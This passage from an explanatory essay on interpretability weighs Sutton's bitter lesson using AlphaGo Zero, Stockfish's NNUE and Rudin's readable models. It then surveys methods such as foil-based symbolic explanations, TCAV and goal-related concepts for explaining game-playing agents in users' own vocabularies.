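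Silver and Sutton offer little direct evidence about language. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. They report that it proves theorems quite differently from people. But although AlphaProof can choose its own methods, it has to write its proofs in a formal language that people designed. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that abandoning human modes of thought may make AI systems harder to interpret.

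### Data, architecture and compulsory terms

These arguments conflate three ways of using human knowledge. In the switch game, a designer could use it as training data by starting the system off with recordings of people playing. The designer could build it into the architecture by choosing a network that treats the board as a grid. Or the designer could require every decision to depend only on the 18 listed concepts.

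A system that starts from human recordings can improve further through its own play. A network built for grids still receives the colour of every cell and can learn what the colour means. Training data and architecture can still hold a system back, for instance if a network's design discards something important. But if the compulsory terms omit a distinction that every good policy needs, such as "switch on", neither more play nor a faster computer will make up for it.

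Constrained reasoning uses human knowledge in this last way. Sutton's essay doesn't separate the three uses, but some of its examples fit this one. Early vision programs had to recognise objects from hand-designed descriptions, so the later stages couldn't use anything the descriptions left out. Sutton is more direct in a set of lecture slides, where he lists defining an agent's state in terms of its experience among the main steps in AI's progress. On this view, even how a system encodes its situation should come from what it has observed and done.

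The distinction also limits the argument to compulsory terms that are incomplete. A critic of compulsory terms can accept human features as optional inputs, since a system can learn to ignore them. A complete list of compulsory terms doesn't lower the best achievable performance, even if every term comes from humans.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go provides the most famous evidence for the bitter lesson. The first versions of AlphaGo learned from human games and used some hand-made features of the position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and received only the current and recent positions of the stones. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

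The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's rating is for a larger network that trained for 40 days.

| Program | Human games in training | Hand-made features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, to start with | Yes | 4,858 |
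| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is a more informative comparison because it used the same learning algorithm, search method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but still used human games and features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Of the 1,446 Elo points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 separate AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Master. Most of the improvement therefore came before the developers removed the human knowledge. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in their own summary of the work, *AlphaGo Zero*, also give most of the credit to the new algorithm.

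The remaining 327 points can't be attributed to the features alone either, because AlphaGo Master, unlike AlphaGo Zero, also began by training on human games and judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end.

Another experiment by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues better isolates the effect of the training data. They trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network and was stronger at first, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught player could beat it. In this case, human data helped early and then held the system back, much as Sutton says.

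However, human choices about architecture remained very valuable. When the researchers trained different networks on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks of earlier versions into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that Go is unchanged when the board is rotated or reflected, although in his essay Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in.

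None of these experiments tests what happens when a system must reason only in human-designed terms. AlphaGo's hand-made features supplemented the stones, so its networks never had to rely on them. Some older programs came closer to such a test. RLGO, for example, judged positions by adding up weights for every possible 3-by-3 pattern of stones, and reached only a weak amateur level. But its formula was also much simpler than AlphaGo's networks, so its weakness may have had little to do with the patterns.

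### Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish is a closer test. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020, it computed the score from chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned in many games. That year the developers added a small neural network, NNUE, that computes the score from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces. The rest of the program stayed largely the same.

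Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the new version, which uses the network, against the old. In 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with more computation per move, it led by 89 points. Counting a draw as half a point, the new version took about 63% of the points in each test.

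The network's lead later grew. A forum post, *SF wiki exploration*, quotes the project's documentation, which puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 rating points behind, a gap at which it would be expected to score about 19%. However, the developers had stopped improving the hand-written evaluation when they introduced the network, so the larger figure compares a method still under development with an abandoned one.

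Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in 2023. By then, the engine used it only when one side was far ahead, where speed mattered more than accuracy. According to the note for *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), the evaluation made up about a quarter of the code, and removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 points. The developers had hoped that it would suggest useful inputs for the network, but this "did not materialize". Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it.

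This result is limited evidence against human vocabulary, because the network's inputs are also human concepts, such as "white knight on f3." These inputs describe the position almost completely, while a count of weak pawns is a summary that leaves things out. The old evaluation also combined its concepts in a formula that people had designed, and a neural network might have made better use of the same concepts. The 90 points therefore measure the combined loss from the summary and the formula. The search may also have hidden some of that loss, because it works with actual moves and can find a threat that the score misses.

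Hand-designed features have since returned. In 2026, Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 dropped some of these as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points and Stockfish 19 up to 44, though each release included many other changes. In principle, the network could have computed the threats from the positions of the pieces, but supplying them means it doesn't have to. So human-designed features can still help one of the strongest chess programs when they are extra inputs and don't restrict what else the program can use.

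### Human design in other places

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. His *A Better Lesson* argues that successful learning systems contain as much human ingenuity as before, and that researchers have only moved it. In networks that label photographs, for example, people designed the first layers to apply the same detectors everywhere in the picture, because an object can appear anywhere. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation. People also choose the architecture for each problem, assemble the training data and use labels to encode what they want the system to learn.

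Brooks also thinks that some missing knowledge causes errors. He cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He writes that people would not make this mistake, because the two signs differ in colour, with red for stop and white for a speed limit. The network had not learned to recover an object's true colour from the pixels, which change with the lighting. Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled bird backgrounds gives this some support, since a model that had to use named attributes was less easily misled than an ordinary network.

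Other objections concern the data and computation that learning requires. Brooks writes that a person may need a handful of examples where a network needs millions, and that only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. He also cites computer architects who think the doubling time for computation on a chip is growing from one year to twenty. If computation stopped getting cheaper, Sutton's argument would lose its main premise, and the early advantage of human knowledge could last. Nielsen agrees that progress in chips will slow, but guesses that specialised hardware and other advances could still make computation a million times cheaper over a few decades.

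Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how elementary particles behave, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

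These cases come from image recognition and physics, and most of them support building human knowledge into the architecture. A user couldn't cite a rule like "apply the same detector everywhere" to explain why a network called something a stop sign. A reader's comment under Brooks's post gives a good general requirement, which is that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. An exact symmetry meets this requirement, but a vocabulary with an important gap fails it because it can exclude every good solution.

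### When the data already come in words

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case that readable models need not be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she writes that complex models often perform no better than much simpler ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of previous offences. She separately argues that explanations of opaque models are unfaithful.

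Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts, uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

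Rudin explains why such models should often exist. Let $L(f)$ be the error of a model $f$, and consider all the models whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{f : L(f) \le \min_h L(h) + \varepsilon\}$$

When data are limited and outcomes are partly random, many models can fit about equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can read, though finding one can take a great deal of computation.

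It also assumes that the available features contain the necessary information. In the earlier switch game with five pushes, leaving out "switch on" added 20.5 points to the lowest average cost for a player who ignored what each push cost. There may be many policies within a smaller margin of the best, but they all require information about the switch, so none uses only the shortened vocabulary.

Later comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Some of these comparisons involve additive models, which fit a separate curve to each column and add up the results, so a person can see the effect of age, for example, on a graph. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability in 68,500 training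 runs.

Larger studies have tested whether neural networks, which learn their own representations, do better on tabular data than decision trees, which split the data on the given columns. In *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that combinations of many trees were more accurate on 45 medium-sized data sets. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 data sets and found a negligible difference between the two approaches on many of them. Both studies are evidence against the idea that learned representations always perform better, but a combination of hundreds of trees is hardly easier to understand than a neural network.

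Specialised methods led on tabular data for years, but general methods have since advanced there too, as Sutton would predict. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, trained a single network in advance on millions of artificial data sets. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed earlier methods, including combinations of decision trees. It took seconds, while the earlier methods needed hours of tuning.

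All of these comparisons give the readable and opaque models the same columns of data. They can show how much accuracy depends on how a model combines human concepts, but not how much it loses because a concept is missing. If a court's records omit something that strongly affects whether people are arrested again, neither the three rules nor the most powerful neural network can use it.

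## How can a system be explained in words it does not reason in?

Sreedharan and colleagues, who built the switch version of Sokoban, developed a way to answer users' questions in the users' own vocabulary without changing how the system decides. The method needs detectors for the user's words and a model in which the system can try out moves.

### The user's alternative

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player climbs through rooms full of traps and collects treasure. In the first room, the player starts on the highest platform and has to fetch a key. Suppose the system plans to climb down to the lowest floor, jump over a skull and carry on to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why the player doesn't just walk left through the skull, or attack it. (The real game has no attack action. The researchers added one for the example.)

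Each of these suggestions is a foil, and starting from a foil suits the questions people ask. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites evidence that people who know a task well are more likely to ask why a plan contains a particular step than general questions about how it works.

The system first runs both foils through its internal model of the game. Walking into the skull ends in failure, while attacking it works but brings the total cost above 20. The plan is therefore better than either foil. If a foil were just as good, the system could adopt it. But the user still doesn't know which feature of the situation makes walking into the skull fail or raises the cost of attacking it.

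The internal model can be a simulator, a neural network or a table, as long as the system can draw sample experiences from it. Each sample consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$, the resulting situation $T(s,a)$ and the cost. Concept classifiers then give the set $\mathbb{C}(s)$ of the user's concepts that hold in a situation.

This makes it possible to describe the game a second time, using only the user's concepts. Such a *symbolic model* lists each action's preconditions, which are the concepts that must hold for the action to be possible, along with the concepts it changes and its cost. The model is accurate for a set of situations $\hat S$ if, for every $s$ in $\hat S$ and every action $a$,

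$$a^{\mathbb{C}}(\mathbb{C}(s)) = \mathbb{C}(T(s,a)) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{cost}^{\mathbb{C}}(\mathbb{C}(s),a) = \text{cost}(s,a)$$

where the superscript marks the symbolic version. In other words, someone who knew only which concepts hold now could predict which will hold after the action, and what the action will cost.

The model only has to be accurate near the plan and the foil, so Sreedharan and colleagues call it local. To collect samples, the system starts from a situation in the plan or the foil and makes a limited number of random moves. A rule that holds around the skull may fail in another room, which is acceptable because the user's question isn't about that room.

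For any finite set of situations, an accurate symbolic model exists in some vocabulary, because one could invent a separate concept for every situation. But a label like "situation 4,711" would explain nothing, so the question is whether the user's own words are enough. The method assumes that an action's preconditions must all hold at once, but it can still handle a condition such as "the player has the key or the door is open" by treating it as one compound concept, which a computer can assemble from the existing classifiers.

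*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also describes how to learn the whole symbolic model, but this can take a lot of work when there are many actions. The system needs only a small part of the model to answer one question.

### Why the player can't walk left

The search for an explanation relies on the fact that a concept can't be a precondition for an action that has ever worked when the concept was absent.

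It begins with the concepts that were absent when the foil failed, because a missing precondition must be among them:

$$H = \mathbb{C} \setminus \mathbb{C}(s_{\text{fail}})$$

The system then samples nearby situations and tries the same action in each. Whenever the action works in a situation $s$, the system removes from $H$ every concept absent from $s$, leaving $H \cap \mathbb{C}(s)$.

Suppose the player is on the lowest floor with the skull immediately to the left. Four concepts on the list are absent from this state: "on a ladder", "holding the key", "on the highest platform" and "skull not on left". In one sample, the player successfully walks left along the highest platform without the key, so the search eliminates "on a ladder" and "holding the key". In another, the player successfully walks left on the lowest floor while the skull is far away, which eliminates "on the highest platform".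 Only "skull not on left" remains. The system can now give the user the explanation that moving left requires the skull not to be on the left, and that this condition was false.

With perfect classifiers, the search never removes a true precondition, but too few samples can leave a false one on the list. Without the walk on the lowest floor, for instance, the system might have reported that the player can only move left on the highest platform. If the list becomes empty, the vocabulary is insufficient to explain the failure.

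An action may have several missing preconditions, but the system reports only one, because social science research suggests that good explanations are selective. The same search can explain why a foil fails when all its actions can be carried out but it never reaches the key. The researchers add an imaginary final action that is possible only at the goal, and the system looks for that action's missing precondition.

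### Why an attack costs too much

To explain the expensive foil, the system needs a minimum cost that holds whenever certain concepts are present. Sreedharan and colleagues call this an abstract cost function:

$$\text{cost}^{\text{abs}}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a) = \min\{\text{cost}^{\mathbb{C}}(s,a) : c_1,\dots,c_k \text{ hold in } s\}$$

In one example, an attack costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left. The whole plan costs 20, so this fact alone rules out the foil.

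For a longer foil, the system finds a minimum cost for each step and adds these up. It first allows one concept per step and chooses the one that gives the highest minimum. If the total doesn't exceed the cost of the plan, it allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on.

In the earlier switch game, the plan cost 9 and the foil was three immediate pushes. Without any concepts, an explanation could include only the fact that each push costs at least 1. This puts the foil's minimum cost at 3, which doesn't show that it costs more than the plan. Adding that the switch is off raises the minimum to 30, which is above the plan's cost.

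However, the system can only find the lowest cost among the cases it samples. If some attacks on the skull have a cost of 15 but the system never samples one, it will wrongly report a minimum of 500.

### How confident the system can be

A concept that held every time an action worked may be a precondition for that action, or it may just be common. Sreedharan and colleagues tell these apart by calculating a probability for each possible explanation.

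Let $q$ be the probability, before any samples, that a concept is a precondition, and let $r$ be the share of all situations in which the concept holds. The system then samples a situation in which the action works and the concept holds. If the concept is a precondition, it had to hold, so this observation had probability 1. If it is not, the researchers assume that it is as common where the action works as anywhere else, so the observation had probability $r$. Bayes' rule gives

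$$P(\text{precondition} \mid \text{concept holds}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,r}$$

After $n$ independent samples of this kind, $r$ becomes $r^n$. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, so that $q = 0.5$, this simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{1+r^n}$$

| Share of situations with the concept | After 2 samples | After 10 samples | After 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.962 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
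| 90% | 0.552 | 0.741 | above 0.999 |
| 99% | 0.505 | 0.525 | 0.732 |

If a rare concept holds in two successful samples, it probably matters to the success. A concept that holds in 99% of situations would usually hold in those samples anyway, so the system would need about 320 samples to be as confident that this concept matters as it is about the rare one after two.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so one apparent success without the concept no longer proves that the action doesn't require it. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time, whether or not the concept holds, and reports the concept absent in a situation where the action worked. This report lowers the probability that the action requires the concept from 0.5 to about 0.012 if the concept holds in 20% of situations, but only to 0.34 if it holds in 99%. For the more common concept, a classifier mistake is about as likely as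 a true absence. The search now removes a concept only when its probability of being required falls below a chosen cutoff.

The formula for costs is the same, except that $r$ is the share of all uses of the action that cost at least the stated minimum. If half of all pushes cost 10, ten supporting samples raise the confidence from 0.5 to 0.999.

The researchers checked both assumptions on Sokoban. For the preconditions, the frequency of an irrelevant concept differed by at most 0.018 between situations where an action worked and situations in general. The assumption about costs was less accurate, with differences that averaged about 0.05 and reached 0.11. The researchers also treated the concepts as independent for simplicity, although the students who supplied them had often described the same thing in different ways. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the formula can give both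 a high probability of being a precondition when only one is.

### Tests in three games

Sreedharan and colleagues tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, the switch game and another version of Sokoban, in which pushing a box from certain pink cells carries a higher penalty. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers themselves wrote ten concepts for each of two screens. For the game with pink cells, seven people supplied 38 concepts, and the researchers kept 32. They then added the negation of every concept, such as "skull not on left" for "skull on left".

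| Game and question | Concepts with negations | Classifier accuracy | Sampling budget | Confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma, first screen: why three foils fail | 20 | 99.72% | 500 | about 0.5 |
| Montezuma, fourth screen: why one foil fails | 20 | 99.72% | 500 | 0.86 |
| Sokoban with a switch: why the foil costs more | 36 | 99.46% | 750 | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban with pink cells: why the foil costs more | 64 | 99.34% | 750 | 0.998 |

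(The accuracy for Montezuma's Revenge is an average over both screens.)

The search found the right explanation every time, including for a version of the switch game in which pushing is impossible while the switch is off. The three foils on the first Montezuma screen were walking right where the player had to jump, stepping off a ledge where there was a ladder, and walking into the skull. The corresponding preconditions were "not on rope", "not on left ledge" and "skull not on left". The original concepts held in 0.05% to 20.6% of situations, so their negations held in 79.4% to 99.95%, which is why the confidence stayed so close to 0.5, as expected from the formula.

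The search still chose the right concept because it had eliminated all the others, in one case after about 100 samples. If the vocabulary is known to contain a missing precondition, the last remaining concept must be the answer. The formula does not include this condition and is applied to each concept separately. This is a practical problem because the researchers want the system to give an explanation only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. At 0.9, the system would have withheld its correct explanation about the skull.

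These experiments show that the search can find the right concept in a list that contains it, but they used only a few foils. The researchers chose the foils themselves and wrote the Montezuma concepts with the likely answers in mind.

The method also assumes that the user and the system divide the task into the same actions. A user may think of "climb the ladder" as one action, while the system chooses each joystick movement separately. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest teaching the system these larger actions much as it learns concepts. For games that involve chance, they suggest simulating the foil many times and explaining its worst, best or most likely outcome.

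### Do people prefer these explanations?

To find out whether people want this kind of explanation, the researchers showed students two explanations for each foil and asked which was more useful. One group of 20 students compared the missing precondition with a statement that the action had failed in that situation, and 19 preferred the precondition.

Another 20 people compared a concept-based explanation of costs with a list of each step's cost. The paper's main table reports that 16 preferred the concept-based explanation, but its appendix reports 14. If people had no preference, a result at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 14 to 6 about 11.5%. The table's p-value, 0.03, matches neither. The preference for concept-based explanations is therefore well supported for failed actions but uncertain for costs.

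Students did not consider the explanations complete. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the completeness of the preconditions at about 3.5 on average and that of the cost explanations at about 3.2. The few who said what was missing mostly wanted to know more about the game, such as which actions would have been possible.

### Words or heat maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. It needs no vocabulary, so it avoids the problem of missing words. Sreedharan and colleagues compared it with concept-based explanations by asking students to play the version of Sokoban in which the player can't push boxes while the switch is off.

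The students had three minutes to finish and could earn a bonus for speed. Whenever they tried an impossible action, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the missing precondition in words, and the other saw a saliency map from a trained agent, with the switch in the highlighted area. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those people had not confirmed that they looked at the explanations. They reported these averages for the other 48, with 95% confidence margins.

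| Explanation | Participants | Seconds to finish | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 35.9 ± 9.7 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The wide margin for the saliency maps suggests that times varied greatly, so a few very slow players may account for much of the gap. The difference in steps is smaller but still substantial.

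The result makes sense because highlighting a switch doesn't show the player what to do with it, while the written explanation stated the game's hidden rule. The study shows that people can use such a rule when the system finds it, but it doesn't show that words are better for every purpose. A player who already knew about the switch might only need a map showing where it was.

Saliency maps can also mislead people about the network itself. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the pictures, some of them wrong. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied more on the object or on the caption. They also showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption were to the network.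 People correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Testing a network for a concept

Kim and colleagues proposed *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), which measures how strongly a concept named by the user affects a network's classifications. The user can choose the concept after training, without changing the network.

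To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to distinguish the two sets from the activations in one layer of the network. The direction in which activations become more "striped" is the concept activation vector, $v_C$. For a zebra picture $x$ with activations $f(x)$, the network's sensitivity to the concept is

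$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

where $h$ is the network's output for "zebra". If $S_C(x)$ is positive, a small change in the activations towards "striped" makes the network more inclined to classify the picture as a zebra. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this is true. If it is true of 90 pictures out of 100, the score is 0.9. The score ignores how large each effect is.

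Any set of pictures will produce some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and reject the concept if its average score doesn't differ reliably from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

On the captioned photographs, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. In other networks, the method confirmed that red was important for fire engines and found that the concept "female" was relevant to aprons. The researchers also tested a network that graded eye disease in people with diabetes and often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. TCAV showed that the network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the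 network to give this sign less weight.

TCAV is still in use. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to predictions of how students interact with teaching videos, and *FastCAV* (2025) calculates the vectors faster while giving similar explanations. But the scores depend on which random pictures the user chooses. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that larger random samples make the sensitivities more stable, but not necessarily the scores. If a concept has no effect on some pictures, a tiny change in the vector can move their sensitivity from just below zero to just above it, which changes the score because the score is the share of sensitivities that are positive.

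TCAV and the foil method of Sreedharan and colleagues both start from concepts that a user defines by examples. A TCAV score describes the network and can show that stripes affect how it recognises zebras, but it doesn't show what would happen if an agent took another action. The foil method describes the consequences of actions, but doesn't show whether the agent's decision depended on the facts in the explanation.

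Baier and colleagues point out that methods for explaining a single decision are inadequate when an agent makes a series of them. A user who knows which features led to an action still doesn't know how it serves the agent's long-term goal or how the agent will deal with its consequences. In the switch game, a test might show that the colour of the switch affects the next step, but the user wants to know how six extra steps can be worthwhile.

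### Concepts that refer to the goal

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) argues that explanations of agents need a different kind of concept, one that comes from human knowledge of the task, applies to many situations and relates to the goal. In chess, "king safety" qualifies because it bears on checkmate, whereas "knight in A4" is only a fact about a position. By the same standard, "skull on left" would presumably be too narrow unless the explanation also mentioned the danger.

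Their system learns to match an agent's moves with sentences such as "fire left engine because it decreases tilt". One network turns the situations before and after a move into a row of numbers $u$, and another turns a sentence into a row of numbers $e$. Training minimises the average of

$$(\lVert u - e \rVert - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs therefore end up close together and mismatched pairs about one unit apart. To explain a new move, the system retrieves the closest sentence from a fixed list.

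Das and colleagues tested this on the board game Connect 4 and on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The system ranked the right sentence among its top choices about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander. They also used the sentences in training, giving an agent extra reward for moves that matched a useful concept. In Connect 4, the agent then needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate.

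To test whether the explanations helped people, the researchers had 75 participants play Connect 4 before and after watching a well-trained agent. Those who saw concept-based explanations improved more than those who saw no explanation, only the agent's next move, or numerical values for all possible moves. In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants, the full explanations did not help, because nearly every moment produced several repetitive reasons. People improved only when the system both left out the less urgent concepts and grouped similar moves, as in "for the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt".

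The numerical explanations used by Das and colleagues list the value of every possible move without naming any concept that accounts for the differences. Das and colleagues compare them to the cost explanations of Sreedharan and colleagues, but they are closer to the plain list of costs that Sreedharan and colleagues used as a baseline. The Connect 4 result therefore doesn't show that the goal-related concepts are better than abstract cost functions.

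The two methods also rely on people in different ways. The foil method needs examples of each concept, then tests which concepts matter for an action. Das and colleagues used rules and expert knowledge to label millions of training samples with the appropriate reasons, so their system learns to retrieve reasons people have already worked out.

### Other situations, examples and summaries

Other recent methods explain an agent by showing a different situation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a model that works backwards from the action a user wanted and generates a situation in which the agent would have chosen it. For the skull, this might be a picture of the same floor with the skull further away. Users reported more satisfaction and trust, and less mental effort, but they still have to notice which difference between the two pictures matters.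 *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied such explanations to reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains an agent's behaviour through representative examples from the agent's experience instead of a human vocabulary. The paper's reason is that concept-based methods usually require a list of concepts or labelled data, which limits their use in reinforcement learning. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also uses demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, but as part of an exchange with the user.

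An agent that already reasons with symbols can answer a question about a foil, an action it didn't take, without any translation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals. Such an agent can give a full explanation of what it did. When a user asks why it didn't do something else, the agent filters that explanation to keep only the reasons that separate the two options.

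*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe an agent's general strategy in ordinary prose, based on what the agent does over many games. Hand-written rules first turn each observation and action into a caption, such as "the agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left". The language model then writes several summaries from these captions, and the system selects a representative one.

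The researchers compared the automatic summaries with ones that experts wrote after watching the same agents. On average, the automatic summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts supported about 84% of the points in the automatic summaries, with partial matches counting as half. In one case, all the experts rejected a claim that the agent frequently checked for walls. Of 192 participants in another study, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to videos of important moments. But when Admoni and colleagues asked people to pick out the described agent from three short clips, those who read a summary did not do significantly better than those who watched a video. A summary may therefore make people feel that they understand an agent better without improving their ability to recognise it.

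The language model's summary depends on a vocabulary that people chose, even though the model can phrase the summary freely. In the grid worlds, the captions describe objects such as keys, doors and obstacles, and their locations. If the rules for writing captions left out the colour of doors, the model would have no evidence that the agent always opened the red door before the blue one.

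## How can the system tell that the words are not enough?

As Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out, a system that keeps its fuller model can detect when the user's concepts don't account for an outcome. Suppose the user's list of concepts for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge lacks "skull not on left", and the user asks why the player doesn't just walk left along the lowest floor. The system runs this foil through its own model of the game, which still represents the skull as pixels or memory bytes. The player dies, and no concept on the list explains why.

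### An empty list

The system can tell that the words are not enough when the precondition search runs out of candidates. In the earlier example, two successful walks to the left eliminated every candidate except "skull not on left". If that concept were missing from the list, no candidate would remain, even though something must distinguish the situations where the action worked from the one where it failed. In the algorithm of Sreedharan and colleagues, the search stops when the list is empty and reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

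When a foil costs too much, the search reports a gap if it can't show that the foil costs more than the plan, even after allowing as many concepts per step as the vocabulary contains. In the switch game, a plan with a six-step detour and three pushes costs 9. Without "switch on" and its negation, every combination of the other concepts also occurs on boards where the switch is on. The search can therefore establish only that each of the foil's three pushes costs at least 1, for a total of 3, which is too low to show that the foil costs more than the plan.

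A small sample can hide this gap. The more concepts the search combines, the fewer sampled boards match the combination. If four boards match, and the switch is equally likely to be on or off, there is a 6% chance that it is off on all four. The search would then return the false result that a push costs at least 10 with this arrangement of walls and boxes. One such error is enough to hide the gap, since 10 + 1 + 1 already exceeds 9. The search tries many combinations, so it has many chances to make one.

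### A foil that the symbolic model permits

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes another signal, for a system that first learns a symbolic model of the whole task. For each action $a$, the system starts with every listed concept as a possible precondition. Whenever the action works in a sampled situation $s_i$, it keeps only the concepts present there:

$$\text{pre}(a) \leftarrow \text{pre}(a) \cap \mathbb{C}(s_i)$$

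It also records which concepts the action makes true or false. If the finished model allows a foil that fails in the system's own model, the vocabulary is incomplete.

The argument assumes that an exact symbolic model exists in some larger vocabulary. Leaving concepts out of that model removes preconditions from actions and never adds any, so the learned model can only err by being too permissive. If a plan works, all the true preconditions hold at every step, including those in the learned model, so the learned model permits the plan too. Any foil that the learned model rules out must therefore fail. But the learned model can also permit plans that fail, as when it has no word for the skull and permits the player to walk into it.

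The argument assumes perfect classifiers and enough samples that more would change nothing. With too few samples, accidental preconditions remain, and the model may rule out plans that work. The argument also assumes that an action requires all its preconditions to hold at once, and that its effects are the same wherever it works. The switch game breaks this last assumption, because stepping on the switch cell turns the switch on if it was off and off if it was on.

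### When the warning never comes

Suppose the true precondition is missing from the list of concepts, but an irrelevant concept on the list was also absent where the foil failed. If this concept holds in 95% of the situations where the action works, it remains a candidate after 10 independent samples with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and the system may offer it as the explanation. This probability falls to 0.006 after 100 samples. With ten such concepts, independent of one another, the chance that at least one remains after 100 samples is about 6%. Neighbouring situations on a random walk resemble each other, so in practice the system would need more samples.

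More samples don't help if the irrelevant concept always accompanies the missing one. In the version of the switch game where the player can't push while the switch is off, suppose a lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on. The lamp is then lit on every board where a push works. If "lamp lit" is on the list and "switch on" is not, no sample will ever rule out "lamp lit", and the system will explain that pushing requires a lit lamp.

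The confidence formula makes this worse. If the lamp is lit on half of all boards, ten successful pushes raise the confidence in the wrong explanation to 0.999. The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common where the action works as anywhere else, which isn't true of the lamp. A user who believed the explanation would correctly predict which pushes fail, except on a board with a broken lamp. A system that samples near its own plan may never reach such a board.

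Real vocabularies contain concepts like this. When Sreedharan and colleagues checked the formula's assumptions on the Sokoban game with pink cells, they set aside a group of concepts highly correlated with the one that determined the cost.

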